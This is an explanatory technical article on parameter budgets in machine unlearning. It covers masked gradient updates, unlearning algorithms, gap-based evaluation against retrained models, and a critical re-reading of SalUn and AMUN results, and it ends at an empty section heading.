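# Parameter Budgets in Machine Unlearning: Changing Only Part of a Network

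## What unlearning is, and what a parameter budget limits

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained machine-learning model, so that the model behaves as though it had never been trained on those data. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Many methods since then adjust all of a model's internal numbers, or parameters, while others change only a limited share, called the parameter budget.

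A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten classes, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. ResNet-18, an image classifier used in many experiments on parameter budgets, has about 11 million. Training starts with random weights and compares the network's outputs with the right answers. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. Training moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, computes a new gradient, and repeats this many thousands of times.

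None of those 11 million numbers belongs to one photograph, so there is no entry to look up and delete. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* that it is hard to quantify how much a given example shaped a deep network's weights.

### Why data has to go, and why retraining is the standard

The oldest motive for unlearning is legal. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which both give people rights to have their personal data erased or deleted. Deleting a record from a database does little if a model trained on it can still reveal it, and generative models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. Developers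 may also have reasons unrelated to privacy, such as discovering after training that some of the data were out of date, mislabelled or planted by an attacker.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, also include copyrighted books and knowledge that could help someone build weapons among the things to remove, and argue that the field has treated two different problems as one. When a user withdraws personal records, only the influence of those records has to be removed. A developer who wants a model that knows nothing about chemical weapons has documents that are only examples of the subject, and must also remove what the model learned about it from documents that nobody listed. They propose calling the privacy task "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a concept. The two tasks are the same if the listed data include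 every training example of the concept, as when an experimenter removes a whole class of images.

The forget set is the data to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. For the privacy task, the ideal result is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone, because the forget set has no influence on such a model.

Retraining is slow and must be repeated for each new deletion request. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports times for CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Retraining a ResNet-18 without a tenth of the data took 43.29 minutes, while a quick unlearning method took 2.64 minutes. Larger models take far longer to retrain, so the retrained comparison tends to be missing for the models where unlearning would save the most computation. *SalUn* itself left it out of one test on the image generator Stable Diffusion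 because of the computation required.

Two retraining runs also never end with exactly the same weights, since the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Formal definitions therefore compare probabilities. Under the definition that Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work, an unlearning procedure succeeds if, for every set R of possible models,

P(retrained model is in R) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearned model is in R) + δ,

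and the same inequality holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, nobody could tell from the finished weights which procedure had produced them. Rigorous tests of this kind require a large number of trained models. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues settle for something looser: the unlearned and the retrained model should have the same distribution of outputs on the forget set. Comparing outputs also avoids a trap, since a network with its neurons in a different order has different weights and computes exactly the same thing.

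### The masked update

A mask is a list of ones and zeros, one per weight. It enters the ordinary training step at a single point, which Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, write out as an equation. In words:

new weights = old weights − step size × (mask × gradient)

The mask multiplies the gradient entry by entry. For example, a network has three weights, 0.50, −1.20 and 0.80, with a gradient of 2.0, 5.0 and −1.0 and a step size of 0.01. With the mask 1, 0, 1, the new weights are 0.48, −1.20 and 0.81. Without a mask, the middle weight would have changed the most, to −1.25. The mask keeps it at −1.20, but it still affects the network's output. The parameter budget is the share of ones in the mask, which is two thirds here. In a ResNet-18 with a budget of 30%, about 3.3 million weights can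 change.

Habbati and colleagues stress that the mask does not alter the loss. It only restricts how the weights can move, so a masked run can never reach a lower loss than the best unmasked one. This is not necessarily a disadvantage, because the goal is to match the retrained model, and the loss is only a rough substitute for that. A method that minimises its loss too far can overshoot the target. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues suspect that a restricted update is easier to tune so that it stops in the right place.

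Every method with a budget therefore has two parts. The selection rule uses the trained model and the forget set to determine the mask. The unlearning algorithm supplies the loss and the steps, and changes only the weights that the mask frees. In principle, any rule can be combined with any algorithm. SalUn, the best-known combination, selects weights by the size of their gradient on the forget set and then trains them on wrong labels. Habbati and colleagues complain that earlier comparisons mostly tested complete methods against each other, which leaves the contribution of the selection rule unknown. The obvious control is a random mask that frees the same number of weights.

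Rules also differ in granularity, meaning the unit they select. A rule may select individual weights, whole channels (groups of weights that each produce one feature of an image) or whole layers. In *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers*, Bao, Lou and colleagues (2025) select building blocks of the language model BERT-base instead of individual weights, which cuts the number of yes-or-no choices from 110 million to about 37,000.

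A parameter budget is always the share of the network that may change, but many papers state the size of a mask as its "sparsity", a word they use in two opposite senses. Bao and colleagues define sparsity as the proportion of modules that stay frozen, so a sparsity of 90% leaves 10% free to change. Fan and colleagues also use higher sparsity to mean that more is frozen. Habbati and colleagues, in their re-examination of SalUn, define it as the share of weights that the mask selects for updating, so a sparsity of 90% leaves 90% free. The two senses give the same budget at 50%, SalUn's usual setting, so a reader who sees only that figure would not notice the difference.

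### Three unlearning algorithms

Random labelling gives each example in the forget set a wrong label, drawn at random from the other classes, and trains the model on it. A photograph of a cat might come back as a truck. The loss has two terms:

average loss on the forget set with wrong labels + λ × average loss on the retain set with correct labels

The forget-set term breaks the link between the forgotten images and their original class. The retain-set term preserves the model's other abilities, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Random labelling can overshoot, because fully optimizing this objective would produce a model that confidently classifies the cat as a truck, which no retrained model would do.

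Reset and fine-tune replaces the selected weights with fresh random values and trains them on the retain set only, while the other weights keep their old values. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues draw the new values from the same kind of distribution that the original training started from, with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer, so that signals passing through the network keep roughly their usual size. The forget set only helps decide which weights to reset and isn't used in training, so the forgetting comes from the loss of whatever those weights had stored. The mask therefore determines both what the algorithm erases and what it can retrain.

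Each step of gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set, computed with its true labels, and lowers the loss on the retain set. In effect, it minimises the retain loss minus some multiple of the forget loss. Raising the forget loss alone is an older and cruder method, and Bao and colleagues note that it degrades models badly. The retain term is meant to limit this damage. For image classifiers, the same idea is often called NegGrad+.

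### Measuring against the retrained model

Forget accuracy is the share of the forget set that the unlearned model classifies correctly. A retrained classifier that has never processed a particular cat photograph will usually still recognise the cat, because it has trained on thousands of others, so forget accuracy should not be expected to fall to zero. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the retrained model classified 94.76% of the forget set correctly, almost the same as its 94.26% on ordinary test images. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues obtained 86.32% and 85.91% with a less accurate model. The figures in each pair are close because a randomly chosen forget set is more unseen data for a retrained model.

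Triantafillou and colleagues argue that unlearning should remove only the knowledge a model has because it trained on the forgotten examples. They illustrate this with a photograph of a cat labeled "chair". A model that trained on the photograph may well answer "chair", while a model that did not will answer "cat", and unlearning should remove this difference. For an ordinary cat photograph with the right label, both models answer "cat", so there is nothing to remove. A forget accuracy of zero is the correct target only in special cases, chiefly when the forget set is a whole class and nothing in the retrained model's training data indicates that the class exists. In other cases, a model that misclassifies every forgotten image has unlearned incorrectly, and an outsider can detect the error.

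The usual summary is therefore the gap, which is the retrained model's value minus the unlearned model's value. If the retrained model scores 90% on the forget set and the unlearned model scores 95%, the gap is −5. The unlearned model has forgotten too little, because it still does better on those images than the retrained model, which never trained on them. If the unlearned model scored 84%, the gap would be +6 and it would have forgotten too much.

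Test accuracy, measured on images outside the training set, shows what unlearning did to the model's general ability. A positive gap there means damage.

A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a model was trained on particular data. In the version that Torkzadehmahani and colleagues use, a simple classifier learns to distinguish "seen" from "unseen" data using the unlearned model's outputs on retain-set images and test images. The experimenters then apply the classifier to the forget set. The score is the share of forgotten images that it labels unseen, so a higher score means that the images look less like training data. The ideal score is again below 100%, because many images are so easy that a model handles them just as well without having trained on them, and the classifier labels those as seen. The retrained model of Fan and colleagues scored only 12.88%.

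The sign of the gap reads differently from one measure to the next, as these invented figures show.

| Measure | Retrained | Unlearned | Gap | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 90% | 95% | −5 | Too little forgotten |
| Forget accuracy | 90% | 84% | +6 | Overshoot |
| Membership inference score | 13% | 6% | +7 | Too little forgotten |
| Test accuracy | 94% | 91% | +3 | Damage |

Some papers misinterpret the sign of the gap or omit it. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues describe all negative gaps as "over-correction", which is backwards for forget accuracy under their own formula. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues define the gap correctly, but in one passage they mistakenly attribute negative values to a forget accuracy that fell too low. Fan and colleagues print gaps without a sign, so a reader has to check the raw values to learn whether a method forgot too much or too little.

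The strength of the attack also matters, because a small gap under a weak attack is little evidence of forgetting. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues tested random labelling, with every weight free to change, on a forget set drawn evenly from all classes of CIFAR-10. When the attack used only the predicted class, the unlearned and retrained models' scores differed by 1.69 points, which looks close to ideal. When it used the model's confidence in its prediction, the gap was −31.55 points. The unlearned model's score was far too high, presumably because training on arbitrary labels had left it unusually unsure about those images.

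### The case for a small budget, and the worry

The argument for changing few weights is that it should do less damage to the model's other abilities and take less computation. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), which covers language models that receive successive removal requests, goes further and treats minimal change as essential to keeping the model useful.

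The argument from damage is strongest when a model receives repeated requests to forget data. Bao and colleagues studied an algorithm that estimates in one step how the weights would have differed without the forgotten data. Each estimate is slightly off, and the errors accumulate. A mask confines them to the selected modules. When all weights could change, BERT-base's test accuracy on a language-understanding task was 84.34% after one request and 83.46% after ten. That drop is less than one percentage point, so ten requests alone would hardly justify the trouble of choosing a mask, and the concern is the damage that many more might cause.

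A small budget also does not guarantee that the damage will be small. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues point out that a weight with a large influence on the forget set may be just as important for similar images in the retain set. If the selection rule picks such shared weights, the network gets worse on the images most similar to the forgotten ones, and average test accuracy may barely change. The argument for a small budget therefore depends heavily on how the weights are chosen.

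A parameter budget does not necessarily reduce computation, because a mask over individual weights still requires computing the gradient for all of them, as *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) acknowledges.

However, a small budget may leave too few weights to make the model forget. With a budget of zero, the unlearned model is the original model, and it still classifies nearly all of the forget set correctly. Forgetting must therefore become possible at some budget above zero. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues ran into this limit with a rule that stops selecting channels once resetting them makes the model misclassify an example. Resetting and fine-tuning only those channels did not lower forget accuracy to the retrained model's level. Fan and colleagues likewise found that SalUn forgot too little when its mask left few weights free to change, and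 too much when it left most of them free.

The effect of a 100% budget depends on the algorithm. Reset and fine-tune then replaces every weight and trains on the retain set alone, which is the same as retraining. This achieves complete forgetting but saves no computation, so a smaller budget compromises on forgetting to reduce computation. With random labelling, the objective leads past the retrained model, so a smaller budget might improve the forgetting itself.

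## Why the choice of weights matters more when fewer may change

If a mask allows half of a network's weights to change, a random mask will include about half of the useful ones. If it allows only one weight in a hundred to change, a random mask will miss nearly all of them. The following calculation illustrates how much this matters in a single training step, using an invented network with ten weights.

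### One small step

For a small move, the loss changes by about the sum, over all weights, of gradient times movement. Song, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models*, use this first-order approximation to analyse fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of data. In a masked update, each free weight moves by the step size times its own gradient, so the approximation becomes

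change in loss ≈ step size × sum of squared gradients over the free weights

The algorithm lowers or raises the loss by this amount, depending on its objective. The mask affects the result only through the sum.

A random mask with budget r includes each weight with probability r, so on average it captures a share r of the full sum. The best mask for a single step takes the weights with the largest gradients. If the ten gradients are 5, 4, 3, 2 and six 1s, their squares are 25, 16, 9, 4 and six 1s, which add up to 60.

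| Budget | Best mask | Random mask, on average | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 30 | 1.8 | 25 |
| 40% | 54 | 24 | 2.3 | 30 |
| 30% | 50 | 18 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 20% | 41 | 12 | 3.4 | 29 |
| 10% | 25 | 6 | 4.2 | 19 |

The ratio keeps rising as the budget shrinks. It equals the average squared gradient of the selected weights divided by the average over all ten, so dropping the weakest selected weight can never lower it. The difference is zero at a budget of 100%, where both masks free every weight, and at 0%, where both free none, so it peaks somewhere in between. Here it grows with each added weight whose squared gradient is above the overall average of 6, so adding a weight with a squared gradient of 9 increases the difference, while adding one with 4 reduces it.

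Whether the choice of weights "matters more" at a 10% budget than at 30% depends on whether the effect is measured as a ratio or a difference. Papers usually report differences, in percentage points of accuracy. An experiment could find, without contradiction, that a selection rule helps most at a medium budget and less at a very small one.

The size of the effect also depends on how unevenly the gradient is spread. If all ten gradients were equal, every mask of the same size would do equally well. Real gradients can be far more uneven than those in the example. Song and colleagues examined a layer of RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, and found that 1% of the weights accounted for 99% of the gradient's norm. If the norm is the usual square root of the sum of squares, those weights account for about 98% of that sum, and the first step achieves about 98 times as much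 with the best 1% mask as with an average random one.

Very little of that advantage remained after a full fine-tuning run. Song and colleagues allowed 0.8 million weights in the model's attention layers to change, chosen either by gradient size or at random. Choosing by gradient size gave 85.9% accuracy, against 83.8% for random choice, on a test of whether one sentence implies another, and 90.4% against 89.5% on recognising paraphrases.

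### A larger step can make up for a poor choice

At a budget of 10%, the sum of squared gradients in the example is 6 for the random mask and 25 for the best mask. To produce the same change in loss, the random mask requires a step size 25/6, or about 4.2, times larger. The squared length of a step is the square of the step size times this sum, which gives 25 for the best mask at a step size of 1 and about 104 for the random mask at 25/6. The squared length is also about 4.2 times larger, so the random mask moves the network about twice as far from where it started.

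Random masks do work if the step is large enough. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned language models of several sizes through random masks and searched for the best learning rate (the step size) at each budget. For the 13-billion-weight model, average performance over eleven tasks was 75.8 with all weights free and 75.2 with a budget of 0.001%. For the smallest model, with 125 million weights, the average fell from 62.4 to 57.0. An image model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 reached 98.5% accuracy with all weights free and 97.8% with a budget of 0.01%.

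The learning rates in these results follow the first-order calculation surprisingly well. A random mask that captures a share r of the sum needs a step 1/r times as large to match the full network. On a sentiment task with the language model Llama 2, the best learning rate was 0.000001 for the full network, 100 times that at a budget of 1%, 1,000 times at 0.1% and 10,000 times at 0.01%. At 0.001% it was 50,000 times, half what the pattern would give. The learning rates on other tasks followed the pattern more loosely.

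Steps this large would normally ruin a network, but Xu and Zhang explain that they don't here because, with fewer free weights, the loss curves less sharply along the directions that remain. For a simple linear model with many more weights than data points, they prove that the curvature shrinks roughly in proportion to the budget, so the largest stable step also grows roughly as 1/r. They also found that the weights moved farther in total when the budget was smaller, as in the ten-weight example. Masked models with a small learning rate kept improving with more training, so they had failed earlier because their weights had not moved far enough.

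This makes it hard to interpret a comparison in which every mask gets the same step size. The random mask is at a disadvantage that grows as the budget shrinks, and a better-tuned step size might remove much of it. Song and colleagues found random selection clearly worse at the smallest budgets, but they don't report tuning the learning rate separately for random masks or for each budget, so the gap may partly reflect step size. The same concern applies to any unlearning experiment with a random control.

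### How much two masks overlap by chance

Researchers sometimes compare two selection rules by how many weights their masks share. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that share no weights.

Any two masks share some weights by accident. Let a network have N weights and let both masks free a share r of them. A random mask contains, on average, a share r of the other mask's rN weights, so the two have r²N in common. Together they cover 2rN − r²N weights, since adding their sizes counts the common ones twice. Dividing gives

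expected overlap = r²N / (2rN − r²N) = r / (2 − r)

The overlap expected by chance between two masks (intersection over union) is 1/3 at a budget of 50%, about 0.18 at 30%, and about 0.05 at 10%. The 50% value is the baseline for the overlaps measured in experiments on removing a whole class, so two rules whose masks overlap by 1/3 at that budget agree no more than random choices would.

In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) drew random 1% masks for a language model with 1.5 billion weights and measured an average overlap of 0.00503, the same value the formula gives.

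The baseline is higher if the random mask frees the same share of each layer as the real mask. Suppose a network has two layers of equal size, and a 10% mask frees 20% of one layer and nothing in the other. A random mask with the same shares overlaps with it by 0.2/1.8, or 0.11, about twice the overlap of a random mask scattered over both layers. Some of the agreement between two rules may therefore arise only because both select more weights from the same layers.

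### Where the simple picture fails

Unlearning takes many steps, and the gradient changes after each one, so a mask fixed at the start may not contain the largest entries later. Song and colleagues tested this by selecting 1% of the weights on the first batch of data and tracking what share of the gradient those weights held on later batches. The share mostly fell only slightly in a pre-trained model but fell more in one trained from scratch.

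The sum depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps. Adam, a very common optimiser, rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. *How Low Can You Go* (2026), a study of very small fine-tuning updates, notes that each weight then moves by about the learning rate per step, however large its gradient. The change in loss becomes the learning rate times the sum of the gradients' sizes, rather than the sum of their squares. In the ten-weight network, the sum of the sizes is 20. At a budget of 10%, the best mask captures 5 and the random one 2, so the ratio between them drops from 4.2 to 2.5.

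The discussion so far has left out the retain set. A well-trained network has a small gradient on that data, so the damage from a short move comes mainly from curvature and grows with the square of the distance. If the curvature were the same for all ten weights, the random mask could achieve the same forgetting with a larger step, but it would do 4.2 times as much damage to performance on the retain set.

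Curvature differs between weights, however, and in *Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning*, Malekmohammadi, Lee and Xiong (2025) argue for updating the weights along which the training loss is flattest. In one test, they trained a small network on 50,000 handwritten digits, 2,500 of them wrongly labeled, then corrected for the wrong labels with a single update to one of its four layers. Updating the flattest layer improved test accuracy most. A comparison of four layers is weak evidence, and the paper is confusing about which weights to choose, because its abstract recommends those with the largest curvature while its argument supports those with the smallest.

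Reset and fine-tune fits the calculation worst. The size of a reset does not depend on the gradient, and changing the step size cannot make it stronger. If the mask misses the weights that store the data to be forgotten, only the later training on the retain set can change what those weights contribute. The choice of weights should therefore matter more for this algorithm than for random labelling.

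The gradient can also be zero. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, consider networks with enough weights to fit every training example perfectly. If a perfect fit also minimises the loss on each example, the gradient is zero on both the forget set and the retain set. They prove that one update built from these gradients leaves the weights unchanged, apart from any random noise the method adds. In the example, all ten gradients would be zero, so no choice of mask would help.

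Practical classifiers only approach this limit, and random labelling avoids it because a model that fits the right labels has a large loss on wrong ones. But random labelling updates the weights using their gradient under the wrong labels, so a rule that ranks weights by their gradient under the right labels may not pick the ones with the largest gradients during unlearning.

### How few free weights are enough

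A separate line of theory studies how many numbers training must be free to adjust. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) train a network by moving its weights only along a few random directions, instead of adjusting each weight separately. Each direction is a fixed combination of changes to all the weights, and training sets only how far to move along each one. They add directions until good solutions appear, and call the number needed the intrinsic dimension.

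*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to pre-trained language models. RoBERTa-Large needed 207 adjustable numbers to reach 90% of its normal fine-tuned performance on paraphrases, and larger models tended to need fewer.

Geometry explains why so few can be enough. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of random directions that is certain to reach the set of solutions. The paper proves that when this set is flat, the intrinsic dimension equals the number of weights minus the dimension of the set. A linear model fitting a single data point has one equation to satisfy, so one random direction is enough, however many weights the model has.

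Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, found that training runs for image classifiers went abruptly from nearly all failing to nearly all succeeding once the number of directions in which the weights could move passed a threshold. The threshold was lower when training started closer to a good solution. Unlearning starts from a trained network, which presumably helps. The choice of directions mattered a great deal when there were few. Between 20 and 60 directions taken from a completed training run were enough for full accuracy, but finding them requires that run first.

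None of these numbers converts directly into a parameter budget, because a random direction moves all the weights and a mask freezes most of them. Suppose the only requirement on a ten-weight network is that its first weight must equal 0.7. The intrinsic dimension is 1, since almost any random direction changes the first weight a little, and training can move along that direction until the weight reaches 0.7. A mask that frees one weight succeeds only if it picks the first, which a random mask does one time in ten. The same caution applies to the most extreme result, from *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). Training 13 numbers brought a language model to 91% on school mathematics problems, but according to *How Low Can You Go*, each number scales fixed random matrices throughout the network.

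Adewuyi and colleagues tested masks in reinforcement learning on mathematics and sorting tasks. Nearly all of the 20 random 1% masks they tried matched or beat training with every weight free, when the masked training used a learning rate 100 times higher. Performance collapsed at budgets of about 0.01% and below. To explain why random masks work, they measured how many directions the gradients effectively used, which was about 44 in a model with 490 million weights, and assumed that no direction depends heavily on any single weight. That assumption rules out cases like the one where the first weight must equal 0.7. The number of directions also does not explain where the collapse begins, because 0.01% of that model is 49,000 weights, over a thousand times 44.

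Fine-tuning also has an easier target than unlearning. Any weights that do the task well are acceptable, whereas an unlearned model should match the retrained one on the forget set and keep its behaviour elsewhere. Block and colleagues propose moving the weights only in directions that, to first order, leave every output on the retained data unchanged. Each output adds one equation that the direction must satisfy. Removing a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set leaves 45,000 images with ten outputs each, or 450,000 equations. A mask that frees more weights than that, about 4% of a ResNet-18, always leaves at least one such direction, while a smaller mask does so only if some equations are redundant. This figure is not a minimum budget, because an algorithm can tolerate small changes in those outputs. Exceeding it does not guarantee unlearning either, because a direction that protects the retained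 data may not produce any forgetting.

Spare capacity seems to help unlearning. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, Alon and Dar (2025) varied the width of image classifiers and tuned each unlearning method separately for each width, because badly chosen settings could severely degrade the results. Networks wide enough to fit their training data perfectly gave the best combination of forgetting and test accuracy. Unlearning changed their decisions near the forgotten images and left most other decisions unchanged. Alon and Dar used no masks, but if the number of free weights is what matters, a 10% budget should constrain a wide network less than a narrow one.

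## SalUn: choosing half the weights by gradient size

SalUn, short for "saliency unlearning", made masks common in unlearning research, and later papers routinely use it as a baseline or borrow its mask. Fan and colleagues released it in October 2023 and presented it at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2024. They adapted saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer, to find the weights that most affect the loss on the forget set.

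### From gradient to mask

The procedure for a classifier has four steps:

1. Run the forget set through the trained model with its correct labels, and compute the gradient of the average loss.
2. Drop the signs, which leaves one score per weight.
3. Free every weight whose score reaches a threshold, usually the median score, and freeze the others.
4. Run random labelling on the forget and retain sets for ten passes, multiplying every gradient by the mask.

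Suppose six weights have gradients of 0.02, −0.90, 0.40, −0.05, 0.10 and −0.30. Their scores are the absolute values, 0.02, 0.90, 0.40, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, with a median of 0.20, so the mask is 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The paper describes the threshold as the median of the gradient itself, but that must be a slip, because the median of the signed values here is −0.015, which would leave all six weights free to change.

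The mask stays the same throughout training, and using it added only about a second to random labelling in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

The rule averages gradients over the forget set before dropping the signs, so a weight with a gradient of +2 on one photograph and −2 on another scores zero, although it matters for both. It also computes the scores with the correct labels, while the training in step 4 uses wrong ones. Because the rule ignores the retain set, it can pick weights that matter just as much for the retained images. *A Unified Gradient-based Framework for Task-agnostic Continual Learning-Unlearning* (2025) tries to correct this with a "balanced" mask that compares each weight's gradient on the new task with its gradient on the retained data.

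### The classifier results

Fan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, used a random 10% or 50% of the training images as the forget set, and averaged results over ten trials. Their summary measure, the average gap, is the mean of the absolute gaps in forget accuracy, retain accuracy (accuracy on the retain set), test accuracy and membership inference score.

| Forget set | Measure | Retrained | Random labelling, no mask | SalUn |
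|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Forget accuracy | 94.76 | 92.39 | 97.15 |
| 10% | Retain accuracy | 100.00 | 99.67 | 99.62 |
| 10% | Test accuracy | 94.26 | 92.83 | 93.93 |
| 10% | Membership inference score | 12.88 | 37.36 | 14.39 |
| 10% | Average gap | 0 | 7.15 | 1.15 |
| 50% | Forget accuracy | 92.09 | 95.20 | 92.25 |
| 50% | Retain accuracy | 100.00 | 99.55 | 94.28 |
| 50% | Test accuracy | 91.72 | 91.31 | 89.29 |
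| 50% | Membership inference score | 19.29 | 41.95 | 16.99 |
| 50% | Average gap | 0 | 6.65 | 2.65 |

With the mask, the average gap fell from 7.15 to 1.15, the smallest of the nine methods compared. But about 96% of the improvement at 10% comes from the membership inference score. SalUn's forget accuracy was no closer to the target, at 2.39 points below it compared with 2.37 points above it for random labelling.

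When the forget set was 50% of the data, the mask improved the membership score and forget accuracy but made retain and test accuracy worse. This fits poorly with the usual argument that a mask protects the model's other abilities. As the forget set grew from 10% to 50%, SalUn's retain accuracy dropped steadily from 99.62% to 94.28%, while random labelling without a mask stayed above 99.3%.

Fan and colleagues also added the mask to three other unlearning algorithms. With a 10% forget set, the average gap fell from 3.78 to 2.37 for fine-tuning on the retain set, from 4.06 to 3.57 for a method based on influence functions (estimates of how each training example affected the weights), and from 4.12 to 4.06 for raising the loss on the forget set. With fine-tuning, forget accuracy fell from 99.37% to 94.67% and test accuracy from 94.06% to 89.89%. This is strange because freezing half the weights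 shouldn't make ordinary training forget more, so the masked run probably used a larger learning rate.

### How much of the benefit comes from the mask

Tuning is a problem for the main comparison too. The search for SalUn's settings covered learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.05 and masks covering 10% to 90% of the weights. The search for unmasked random labelling covered only learning rates, from 0.001 to 0.1. SalUn therefore had an extra setting to adjust and could use smaller steps. Because the search varied the mask size, SalUn's best classifier results may not have used a budget of exactly 50%.

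Results on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, also suggest that the unmasked method can do much better than it did on CIFAR-10. When 10% of the data had to be forgotten, its average gap was 3.23, compared with 0.53 for SalUn. At 20%, the gaps were 0.89 and 0.82. The unmasked method's membership score was 11.75 points too high at 10% but only 0.84 points too high at 20%. Doubling the forget set shouldn't cause this improvement, so the settings are a likelier explanation.

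In *AMUN*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025) independently compared random labelling with and without SalUn's mask. They searched learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.1 for every method, chose the settings on a separate forget set, and averaged 27 runs. They also used a stronger membership inference attack and measured how well it distinguished forgotten images from test images, where 50% is no better than guessing. With a 10% forget set, random labelling had an average gap of 1.74 without the mask and 1.44 with it. With a 50% forget set, the gaps were 1.38 and 1.36.

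The advantage is also small under the older kind of attack, at 1.64 against 1.56 and 3.29 against 3.06. With a 10% forget set, the unmasked model's membership score was 10.94, close to the retrained model's 12.53 and far below the 37.36 in the SalUn paper. However, both versions reached their scores by forgetting very little. Each still classified about 99.2% of the forget set correctly, against 94.49% for the retrained model.

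In both papers, SalUn's mask tends to bring random labelling closer to the retrained model, but the effect is about six points in one and at most 0.3 in the other when 10% of the data is removed. The smaller estimate seems more trustworthy because the unmasked method had a wider search. Neither comparison shows whether gradient size is a good way to choose the weights, since a random mask of the same size might have helped as much. Habbati and colleagues later tested this for removing a whole class and found that SalUn's choice of weights had no distinguishable benefit in what the network still encoded.

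### With and without the retain set

AMUN is a different unlearning algorithm, and its results help show when a mask is useful. For each image in the forget set, it finds a nearby adversarial example, an almost identical image that the trained model misclassifies. It then trains the model on this altered image, using the model's wrong answer as the label. This lowers the model's confidence around the original image without contradicting much of what the model has learned elsewhere.

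Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested AMUN with and without SalUn's mask, in one setting where training could also use the retain set and in another where it could not. The second setting matters in practice because a company may no longer hold the original training data, or may not be allowed to use it. These are the average gaps under the stronger attack:

| Retain set | Forget set | AMUN | AMUN with mask | Random labelling | Random labelling with mask |
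|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 10% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.74 | 1.44 |
| Available | 50% | 0.33 | 0.36 | 1.38 | 1.36 |
| Unavailable | 10% | 1.94 | 1.77 | 4.31 | 4.11 |
| Unavailable | 50% | 2.51 | 2.00 | 4.29 | 4.40 |

With the retain set, the mask made AMUN slightly worse, but by less than the variation between runs. Without the retain set, the mask helped, most clearly for the 50% forget set, where retain accuracy rose from 95.66% to 96.59% and test accuracy from 89.43% to 89.98%. The average gap improved by 0.51, about five times the standard deviation of either result. The benefit is less certain for the 10% forget set, where the improvement of 0.17 is only slightly larger than the unmasked method's standard deviation of 0.13.

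The paper's explanation is that the mask acts as a regulariser, limiting how far training can change the model. Training on the retain set already provides such a limit, because damage to the model's performance on the retained images raises the loss, and later steps repair it. Without those images, the loss doesn't reflect the damage, and freezing weights is one of the few protections left.

That protection is useful only if the algorithm can forget. Without the retain set, random labelling left forget accuracy at 100% with or without the mask, so it achieved essentially no forgetting. The experiments also tuned the mask's size between 10% and 90% and included no random masks. They support freezing some weights when the retain set is missing, but they don't show which weights to freeze or how many.

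### Other budgets

On the CIFAR-10 classifier, small budgets led to too little forgetting and large ones to too much, so Fan and colleagues considered 50% a reasonable compromise. The results were similar when they tried to make an image generator forget airplanes. At a budget of 90%, it forgot airplanes but produced worse images of other things, and at 10% it still drew airplanes.

SalUn may have failed at 10% because the learning rate was too low, rather than because the mask freed too few weights. Smaller masks can need larger steps, and the paper lists only one learning rate for SalUn on this generator, 0.0001.

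Fan and colleagues also searched for the best budget, in steps of ten percentage points, as the forget set grew. Larger forget sets favoured smaller budgets, although forgetting more images might seem to require changing more weights. They reason that a larger forget set affects the model more strongly, so the mask has to restrict the changes more. That explanation fits the decline in SalUn's retain accuracy, but training settings that were too aggressive for large forget sets would also explain the decline.

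*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested a related method that selects singular directions (patterns of change that each involve a whole matrix of weights) instead of single weights, and found that results depended less on the share kept. On a random 10% of CIFAR-10, the average gap was 1.86 with 10% of the directions kept and 1.10 with 70%. Forget accuracy was also higher with fewer directions, at 98.27% against 97.06%, so the method again forgot less. As with random directions, these shares are not parameter budgets.

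### Image generators

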